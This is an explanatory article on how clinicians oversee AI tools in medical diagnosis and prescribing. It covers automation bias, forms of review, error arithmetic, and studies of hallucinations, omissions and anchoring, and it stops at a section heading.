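# Human oversight of AI in medical diagnosis and prescribing: how errors escape clinicians and how to monitor for them

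## How AI advice reaches a patient and who is meant to check it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, mostly as warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. In the past few years, doctors and nurses have also started using large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which are AI models trained on text that can answer questions and write documents. Clinicians use LLMs to look up treatments, write notes and, less often, help diagnose patients.

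All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a clinician reviews the output and can reject or correct it. How much safety this adds depends on how often the clinician notices a mistake, which varies with the kind of system, the kind of mistake and when someone checks.

### The kinds of system

Drug alerts are the most familiar form of automated advice. For example, a doctor who orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient already taking warfarin, a blood thinner, may see an on-screen warning that the combination can cause bleeding. Many alerts follow fixed rules that a pharmacist could read and dispute.

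A risk score turns a patient's measurements into a number. Software on a hospital ward might use temperature, pulse, blood pressure and blood tests to estimate the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and page a nurse when the estimate crosses a threshold. Image-reading software works on scans and photographs, and might mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram or label the whole image normal. Similar software reads electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and prints a diagnosis at the top of the page.

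LLM assistants answer questions asked in ordinary language. A doctor asks which antibiotic suits a pregnant woman with a kidney infection and gets a few paragraphs with references. Note-writing tools record the consultation and draft the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs. A wrong dose in the note can affect later treatment, because the next doctor to open the record may well prescribe it. Systems that renew prescriptions come closest to acting alone. When a patient with steady blood pressure asks for more of the same tablets, the system decides whether to grant the request, as one now does in a Utah programme.

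These outputs reach the clinician in different ways, which affects how likely the clinician is to check them. An alert interrupts the clinician's work, a risk score that stays below its threshold produces no message, and an AI-drafted sentence in the note looks just like one the doctor wrote.

### How many clinicians use them

Surveys from 2026 found that most US physicians use AI, but their estimates of how many differ. The headline figure in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is 81%, but that includes 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers. The share who used AI for at least one purpose in their work was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The most common uses were reading and paperwork. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports figures of 39% for summaries of medical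 research and standards of care, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis.

Daily use is now common too. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, in which more than half of physicians used AI every day. According to TechTarget, the share of physicians in Doximity's polling who used AI at all rose from 47% in April 2025 to 63% in January 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI daily. Both companies sell software to clinicians, and Doximity's January figure came from its own members, who may be more comfortable with digital tools than their colleagues are. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, although the upward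 trend is hard to doubt.

Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of OpenEvidence, an LLM assistant for clinicians. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent the assistant about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. More than half of the questions concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and treatment came up far more often than diagnosis, which made up 13.9%.

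Clinicians often asked the platform about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic puts the share of such questions at 88% in emergency medicine, the highest of any specialty, and at 35% in the lowest. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their numbers. An article on the French-language site iamedicale, *OpenEvidence* (2026), infers that clinicians often consult the AI where they are least able to check its answer. It adds that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam questions, so the reliability of such tools on treatments and doses is largely unknown.

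Some doctors do not know that there is AI advice to check. In the 2024 survey reported in the American Medical Association's *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), 41% of physicians were not certain whether the clinical tools in their practice used AI.

### From a symptom to a dispensed drug

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman with high blood pressure tells her family doctor that her heart sometimes flutters. A nurse records an ECG, and the machine prints "atrial fibrillation" at the top. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, which can cause a stroke. But the reading is wrong, and what she has is harmless extra beats.

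**The doctor** is the first person who could stop the error, by reading the tracing herself. Nobody later will have a better chance, because she has the tracing, the patient and the machine's reading in front of her. But *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients then received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

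Suppose this doctor accepts the machine's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. She asks an LLM assistant whether a 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure needs a blood thinner. The assistant answers yes and gives references. The answer is correct for the question she asked, and she could check every reference without finding a fault. A note-writing tool then drafts the visit note with atrial fibrillation as the diagnosis, and she signs it. The diagnosis is now in the record under her name, with nothing to show that it began as machine output.

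She orders the blood thinner. The prescribing software checks the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and shows no alert because the drug and dose are right for the recorded diagnosis. The pharmacist reviews the order next. Pharmacists are well placed to catch a doubled dose or a dangerous combination, but this one has the order and the list of medicines, not the ECG.

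**The patient** may know something the others do not, such as that a cardiologist told her years ago that her extra heartbeats were nothing to worry about. She can raise this only if somebody explains what the new tablets are for.

**A later audit** is the last chance to catch the error. A cardiologist might re-read a batch of the practice's ECGs, or a clinic might review everyone who takes a blood thinner. By then the patient may have run a needless risk of bleeding for months. Each renewal before then is another chance to ask why she takes the drug, but a clinician who only confirms that nothing has changed will miss the error.

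Three people could have stopped this error before she took the first tablet, but only the doctor had the tracing. If the doctor had instead picked the right drug and the software had filled in ten times the dose, the pharmacist would probably have been the better safeguard. A hospital can therefore learn little from counting the checks on a pathway unless it also knows what information each checker has.

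### Automation bias

The doctor's lapse over the ECG is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the standard definitions of the two kinds of error it produces. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as the doctor did when she prescribed. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. She would have made an omission error if the machine had printed "normal" over a real case of atrial fibrillation and she had sent the patient home because of it.

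Omission errors are easy to underrate because the screen shows no bad advice to disagree with. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. Drug alerts have the same weakness. In the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software.

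The idea came to medicine from aviation and from process control, the running of plants such as refineries and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant leaves its operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and to take over in an emergency with skills they no longer practise. In aviation, autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews grew complacent. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. Many doctors share Bainbridge's concern about skills. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause today's students and residents to lose some of their skills.

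People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. These conditions are common in hospitals. As a system improves, its remaining errors can therefore become harder to catch. Training and design can weaken this tendency to miss errors but cannot reliably remove it.

Some missed errors come from a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias. An emergency doctor who asks about a rare skin disease may check the answer carefully and still not know enough to see that it is wrong, so telling that doctor to be more vigilant will not help much.

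### Four forms of oversight

Under *review before action*, a clinician must approve each output before it affects the patient. Most hospitals that say they keep a human "in the loop" mean this kind of review. The reviewer sees one case at a time, so a fault that affects one output in fifty looks like an isolated error, if she notices it at all. She also can't easily see what the output leaves out, or question a false premise that entered the record earlier, such as the ECG reading above.

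*Review after action* means that a clinician checks some or all of the decisions after they have taken effect. The reviewer may have later evidence, such as a repeat test, a side effect or a phone call from the patient. But by then the patient has already taken the first dose, and patients who were harmed and went elsewhere for treatment may never appear in the records under review.

*Checking a sample* can happen before or after someone acts on the AI's output, but either way most cases go unexamined. It works well for estimating how often common errors occur but is unreliable for finding rare ones. If one output in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a reviewer who reads 100 random outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous mistakes.

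With *escalation*, the system decides the routine cases and hands the doubtful ones to a clinician. This saves the most labour, but it depends on the system correctly identifying which cases are doubtful. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable model can rate a cancer as low risk, with full confidence, when the patient is unlike those in its training data. Such a case isn't handed over, so no clinician sees it.

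### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula connects these forms of oversight to patients:

errors reaching patients = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 2% of them are wrong, and clinicians review every output and correct 60% of the errors. The clinicians correct 120 of the 200 errors, and the other 80 reach patients.

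Other arrangements change what happens to the same 200 errors. In the table, the reviewer's skill is 60% for every arrangement. Under escalation, the system is assumed to hand over a tenth of its cases, containing half of the errors.

| Arrangement | Outputs a clinician examines | Errors stopped in time | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output before action | 10,000 | 120 | 80 |
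| Escalation of 10% of cases | 1,000 | 60 | 140 |
| Check of a random 5% before action | 500 | 6 | 194 |
| Review of every output after action | 10,000 | 0 (120 found later) | 200 |

A random sample stops almost nothing. Its use lies in revealing the error rate, so that somebody can fix or switch off the system.

Suppose the hospital buys a better model, which is wrong only 1% of the time. Because it is quick and pleasant to use, staff use it three times as often. If clinicians still catch 60% of errors, 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 120 errors reach patients, 50% more than before. Even doubling use would have cancelled the improvement. If use stays at the original volume, but clinicians trust the better model more and catch only 20% of its errors, 80 errors reach patients, the same number as with the worse model.

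A larger count does not necessarily mean patients are worse off. Clinicians also make mistakes without AI, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct software advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. The formula leaves out that benefit and gives a misspelt street name and a fatal overdose equal weight.

When several people check in turn, a later check helps only if that person can detect the kind of error the earlier ones missed. If a pharmacist catches half of the 80 errors a doctor misses, 40 remain. But if the errors are like the false ECG reading, a pharmacist without the tracing will catch almost none of them, and about 80 will remain.

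The formula is harder to apply to a real product than it looks. For OpenEvidence, the first term is public, at 271 million questions in two and a half years, but the *JAMA* study did not measure how many answers were wrong or whether they changed anyone's care.

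## Errors that are hard for a reviewer to see

The 60% detection rate in the calculation above averages over very different errors. Almost any doctor would notice a pregnancy test ordered for an 80-year-old man, but few would notice that a sensible-looking plan lacks one blood test. How hard an error is to notice depends on what the reviewer must know, look up or work out to notice it.

| Kind of error | Example | What the reviewer needs |
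|---|---|---|
| Absurd output | A pregnancy test for an 80-year-old man | Attention |
| Plausible false statement | Twice the maximum dose of a drug the doctor rarely prescribes | Knowledge of the right dose, or a reason to look it up |
| Real source misread | A genuine trial, cited for a kind of patient it excluded | The trial report and time to read it |
| Missing advice | A plan for new headaches in a 70-year-old that leaves out the blood test for inflamed arteries | Her own idea of a complete answer |
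| Right in general, wrong for this patient | The standard dose of a blood thinner for someone with failing kidneys | The laboratory result or note that the system lacked |

The rows run roughly from easy to hard to spot, except for the last. A reviewer will spot that error at once if they have just read the kidney results, but has almost no chance if they haven't read them.

### False statements and misread sources

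A hallucination is a statement by an AI model that is false or that its source does not support. It usually has the same confident tone as the true statements around it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Junior clinicians in the study worked through simulated cases and noticed only 15.8% of the hallucinations in text from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

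UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which the pharmacist Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. A doctor can catch the first error in a minute with a drug reference, if she thinks to check. The second is harder to catch because the research is real, and she has to know which patients it covered. These two examples are not enough to estimate how often such errors happen.

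*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that a new OpenEvidence model had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Bergsbaken's team did their study before that model came out, so the new model may do better on their questions. But the questions doctors have at work often come without the relevant facts and the list of possible answers that an exam question supplies.

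*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a comparison published by Doximity, which found that general-purpose models made dosing errors and that its own new dose-checking tool did better. This is weak evidence about whose tool is safest, because Doximity has a commercial interest in the result.

References help a reviewer only if she checks them, and checking them properly takes most of the work the AI was meant to save. Ashoo separates three checks. The doctor first confirms that the source exists and contains the claim. She then judges whether the model interpreted the source correctly, including the source's limits and the patients it excluded. Finally, she decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and suits her patient.

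AI answers fairly often fail even the first check, which is whether their references are accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on 203 orthopaedic exam questions, and it answered 78.3% correctly. The researchers examined the references in 88 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and found invented or misrepresented references in 33%. The rate was 50% among the wrong answers and 15.9% among the right ones. Since most of GPT-5's answers were right, the rate across the whole exam would be nearer 23%. A bad reference is therefore a useful warning sign, but half of the wrong answers examined had accurate references.

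An AI model can also reach a correct conclusion but give reasons that its source does not contain. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5) on judging the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials from the trial reports. The models were assessing published research, not patients. For each judgement, software retrieved up to five passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 checked whether they supported what the model had written. It found support for only 60–65% of the judgements. Yet GPT-5's overall judgement of whether a trial was at risk of bias matched that of the human reviewers every time.

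The true level of support is probably higher. The measured level rose when the software retrieved more passages, so the evidence for some "unsupported" statements must have been elsewhere in the report. GPT-5 also judged its own output as well as that of the other two models. The study still shows why agreement with the AI's conclusion is a poor check on its reasoning.

### Missing advice

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because a reviewer can check every line of the AI's answer against a textbook and find them all true. To see what is missing, she has to make her own plan first and compare it with the AI's, which few people do when they have asked for help because they were short of time or unsure.

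*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on such omissions. Its benchmark, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), was built from 100 real consultations in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist about a patient. The researchers used eight LLMs to list things a doctor might do next, and reduced the lists to 4,249 options. Three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale. Leaving out an option rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only when all three raters put it in the severe category.

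The omission here is the AI's. It turns into the doctor's omission error if she fails to fill the gap.

Wu and colleagues revised the benchmark in mid-2026, adding newer models and ten variants of each case with irrelevant details changed.

| | First version, December 2025 | Revision, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the main analysis | 31 LLMs | 20 LLMs and 4 clinical tools |
| Cases with a potentially severe error | about 9% to 22.2% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
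| Same figure for advice to do nothing | about 29% | 37% |
| Severe errors that were omissions | 76.6% | over 80% |

The specialised clinical tools did best in the revision. Among general-purpose models, the rate ranged from 8.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the July round also included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that Doximity's assistant came first. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that a rigorous study would not let a system ask for a re-test. AMBOSS, which sells a rival clinical tool, says its own product ranked first. The paper found no significant difference among the four clinical tools, so a hospital should not choose between them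 based on this ranking.

These percentages are the share of cases in which a severe error was possible if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan. They don't measure how many of a hospital's patients will be harmed. The automated grader was strict, and often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

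The models made 76.6% of their severe errors by omission. In the first version, a program that picked options at random made 64% of its severe errors that way, presumably because the list contained more vital steps to omit than dangerous ones to suggest. The models' share is higher, but by less than the 76.6% alone implies. Lazarus applies that figure to harmful errors in general, but it covers only severe ones. Omissions made up about half of all harmful errors.

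Model rankings are less stable than the finding about omissions. Llama 4 Maverick ranked among the five safest models in the first version but was the worst general-purpose model in the revision. The model had not changed, so the test must account for the drop.

A second benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), found the same imbalance, with all six models scoring higher for harm by omission than for harm by commission. Mistral Large had the smallest gap (0.86 for omission and 0.61 for commission), and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest omission score, 2.28. The grader was Anthropic's Opus, which was also one of the models tested and had the lowest omission score.

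Doctors forget things too. In NOHARM's first version, the best LLM scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten internal medicine physicians who worked without AI. For the revision, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, and access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans. The physicians still left out many appropriate steps that the model had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's. The physicians and the model had evidently each thought of steps the other missed. An omission by the AI is dangerous mainly when the doctor has not made her own plan to compare with the AI's.

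### What AI-written notes leave out

The reviewer of a visit note has the advantage of having been in the room, so she may remember that the patient mentioned chest pain even if the draft omits it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured how much LLM-drafted notes leave out. Its 18 experiments used different prompts and workflows, and each generated notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

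Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

The two percentages have different denominators, so counts per note are a better comparison. On average there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. Omissions were typically less serious than hallucinations, but they were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

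Some hallucinations are easier to spot than others. The most common type, at 43%, was fabrication, which appeared mostly in the plan section, where the doctor has good reason to read closely. Another 30% were negations, in which the note reverses what the patient or doctor said. A false "no chest pain" looks routine, and a tired reader could easily pass over it.

The error rates depend heavily on how the developers set up the software. Better instructions cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. A version that first extracted facts from the transcript produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The overall averages therefore mix good designs with ones too poor to sell. Asgari and colleagues were testing their own note-writing system, and at least one of them works for Tortus AI, a London company.

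The doctors in this study found the omissions by going through the transcript line by line. A doctor who signs a note between appointments relies on memory, and a colleague who reads it a year later has only the note. Omissions are also hard to spot in AI-drafted discharge documents, which researchers have tested in a separate trial.

### Right in general, wrong for this patient

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant for the dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, for a patient with a clot in the leg. The assistant gives the standard answer, 1 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day. But this patient's kidneys barely work, and the usual advice for such patients is to inject that dose only once a day. Nobody told the assistant about the kidneys. Its answer states the standard dose correctly, so a doctor who checks the cited reference will find the same dose there.

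The doctor can catch this if she knows the kidney result and connects it with the drug. A better model would help only if it prompted the user for the result or had access to the record. Even then, the record may lack the result, because the test may have been done at another hospital or not at all. Automated prescription renewals in Utah have the same problem.

NOHARM probably understates this kind of error. Wu and colleagues added clarifying details where the original consultations contained too little information to interpret, and they acknowledge that this may have improved the results of both models and physicians. In ordinary use, the doctor decides what to type and may leave out a fact because she doesn't realise it is important.

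### The same mistake for thousands of patients

Different clinicians make different mistakes. One doctor remembers a dose as higher than it is, another as lower, and most remember it correctly. When many doctors consult the same model, they can all receive the same wrong answer.

Suppose 3,000 doctors need to know the dose of a particular drug this month. If each relies on memory and 2% are wrong, 60 patients get a wrong prescription. If they all instead ask one model, which has a 2% chance of being wrong about any given dose and always gives the same answer to the same question, the expected number of wrong answers is still 60. But there is a 98% chance that none are wrong and a 2% chance that all 3,000 are.

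Real models are less uniform than that, since their answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. But NOHARM suggests that their errors do repeat, because a model that did badly on one variant of a case tended to do badly on the others. When Wu and colleagues compared results across variants, differences between cases accounted for 50% to 85% of the variation, and differences between variants of the same case accounted for the rest.

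Each reviewer sees one case at a time, so the pattern is visible only to somebody who can compare many cases, such as a pharmacist who receives the same odd dose from several doctors, or the company that runs the model. However, the company can then correct the error for everyone at once, which is not possible with 60 separate lapses of memory.

Asking a model to check its own answer helps less than asking a different model to check it. In NOHARM's tests, review by another model improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models.

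### Errors that fall unevenly

A repeated error can affect some patients more than others. Suppose a system is wrong for 8% of patients in a group that makes up one patient in twenty, and for 2% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 2.3%, which looks acceptable. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would see about one patient from that group each day, and one error in the group every two or three weeks. She has little chance of noticing that the system is wrong four times as often for these patients.

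Sometimes the error comes from the measurements. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high in people with dark skin. A risk score that uses those readings can underestimate how ill these patients are. The reviewer sees a normal oxygen level and an unremarkable score, so she has no reason to take the blood sample that would reveal the error.

Patients with complicated illnesses may also face more errors than average. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark of whether models recognise serious cases, tests more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In an audit, the models gave unsafe answers in 27.0% of the cases the benchmark's developers had set aside, compared with 14.8% of those they kept. The comparison is tentative because AI models wrote the reference answers and clinicians have not finished checking them. If it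 holds up, the benchmark's headline scores overstate how safe the models are for complex patients, whose plans are also the hardest for a doctor to check for gaps.

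## Why doctors accept wrong diagnostic advice

Doctors sometimes accept an AI error even when they have the knowledge and equipment to catch it. Suppose a 68-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain in his left side and traces of blood in his urine. The doctor types this into an AI assistant, which suggests a kidney stone. In fact his aorta, the body's main artery, has swollen in his abdomen and begun to leak, and he could die within hours. The doctor learned at medical school that the two conditions look alike, and an ultrasound machine down the corridor could show the swelling, but she may still send him home with painkillers. Researchers have studied why doctors accept such errors, mostly in experiments with written cases or stored images.

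### The first suggestion and the search that follows

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. A doctor who reads "kidney stone" before forming her own view starts from that diagnosis and may not move far enough from it.

Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The specialists judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The researchers treated the second answer as a weighted average:

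final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The AI's weight, w, was about 0.44, so a specialist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. That shift can affect treatment, because one common kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, the laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation.

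It is sensible to give an adviser's estimate some weight, about half if the adviser is independent and equally good. But the specialists also moved towards AI estimates that were worse than their own, though not as far. Some of the measured movement may not be anchoring, because a specialist who ignored the AI would still tend to agree with it whenever both were close to the truth. The experiment had no second round without AI for comparison.

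Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with some giving an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and others seeing the suggestion first. The researchers called physicians deferential if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct. When an LLM explained the suggestion, showing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. But the experiment had eight versions with about 19 physicians in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

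Once a doctor has a candidate diagnosis, she tends to look for evidence that fits it. She asks the man whether he has had kidney stones before, and he says yes. She does not scan his aorta, because she sees nothing about it on the screen. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained this behaviour by noting that people have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

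Experiments with medical images give only limited support for the idea that an explanation restarts the doctor's search for a diagnosis by providing something to test. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

Explanations can also direct readers to evidence that seems to support a wrong answer. In a companion experiment by Xu and colleagues, members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI wrongly classed one mole as melanoma, and the LLM justified this by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. A reader who checks will find the mismatch, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical.

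A doctor may stop looking sooner if the AI agrees with her. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and the change in confidence was usually upwards. The residents did no second reading without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking again.

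### Trust, fluent wording and the cost of checking

The assistant may have been right about the doctor's last 50 patients before it gets the man with the leaking aorta wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues simulated such a track record. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

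The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The higher figures come from readings with correct advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. All the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions at the start, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trust built by those suggestions from the effect of seeing a wrong answer.

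Doctors can also trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who received an intervention meant to calibrate their trust still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

Older software might have printed only "kidney stone". An LLM can add a fluent paragraph explaining that stones cause sudden pain in the side and often leave blood in the urine. That explanation is true, but it doesn't rule out a leaking aorta.

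Such explanations swayed members of the public in the skin experiment. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and a prediction with an LLM explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation.

The primary care physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpreted this as resilience, but the physicians had a harder task than the public, and without AI their first-choice diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more than they did.

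The evidence that fluency makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice is only suggestive. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis when an LLM explained it, even though the explanations contained errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent models worsen automation bias but found no direct test of this in the studies it reviewed.

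Medical students near the start of their training are easier to mislead. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 111 students into three groups of 37 and gave each student 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI explanations and one received misleading explanations, which often used true premises to reach a false conclusion. The table gives the results reported by Solan (2026) in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

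| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer use their own doubts to judge when to ask for help.

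The explanations were similar in length and format, but some were far more persuasive than others, so an argument's content evidently matters as well as its polish. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of those without an explanation. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

It would be a mistake to apply these results to practising doctors. The students scored 21% unaided, about what guessing would produce on questions with five options, so they had little knowledge to test an explanation against. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, that the setting was artificial and the students were unsupervised. But in a different trial, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in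 rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the LLM alone.

Finally, checking takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. If an assistant is right 19 times in 20 and a proper check takes five minutes, a doctor who asks it 20 questions a day would spend 100 minutes checking to find one error. Skipping the check does no harm on the other 19 questions, so she learns from daily experience to skip it.

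How hard advice is to check may matter as much as the doctor's workload. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias, often attributed to multitasking, even in people with a single task, possibly because the machine's output was hard to verify.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) examined whether doctors trained in the weaknesses of AI still accept its wrong advice. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and tested 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

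Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. If they wished, they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

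Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, it would be about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a planted error was probably even larger.

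Both groups had access to AI advice, and the control group's advice was correct, so the trial measures the difference between good and bad advice. It does not show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The flawed advice did harm if unaided physicians would have scored 80% on these cases, but it helped if they would have scored 65%, because half of the recommendations were sound.

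The trial also can't show how much the course helped, since everybody took it. Wrong advice still had a substantial effect on doctors after 20 hours of training. A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings would reduce this effect.

### When wrong advice comes with citations

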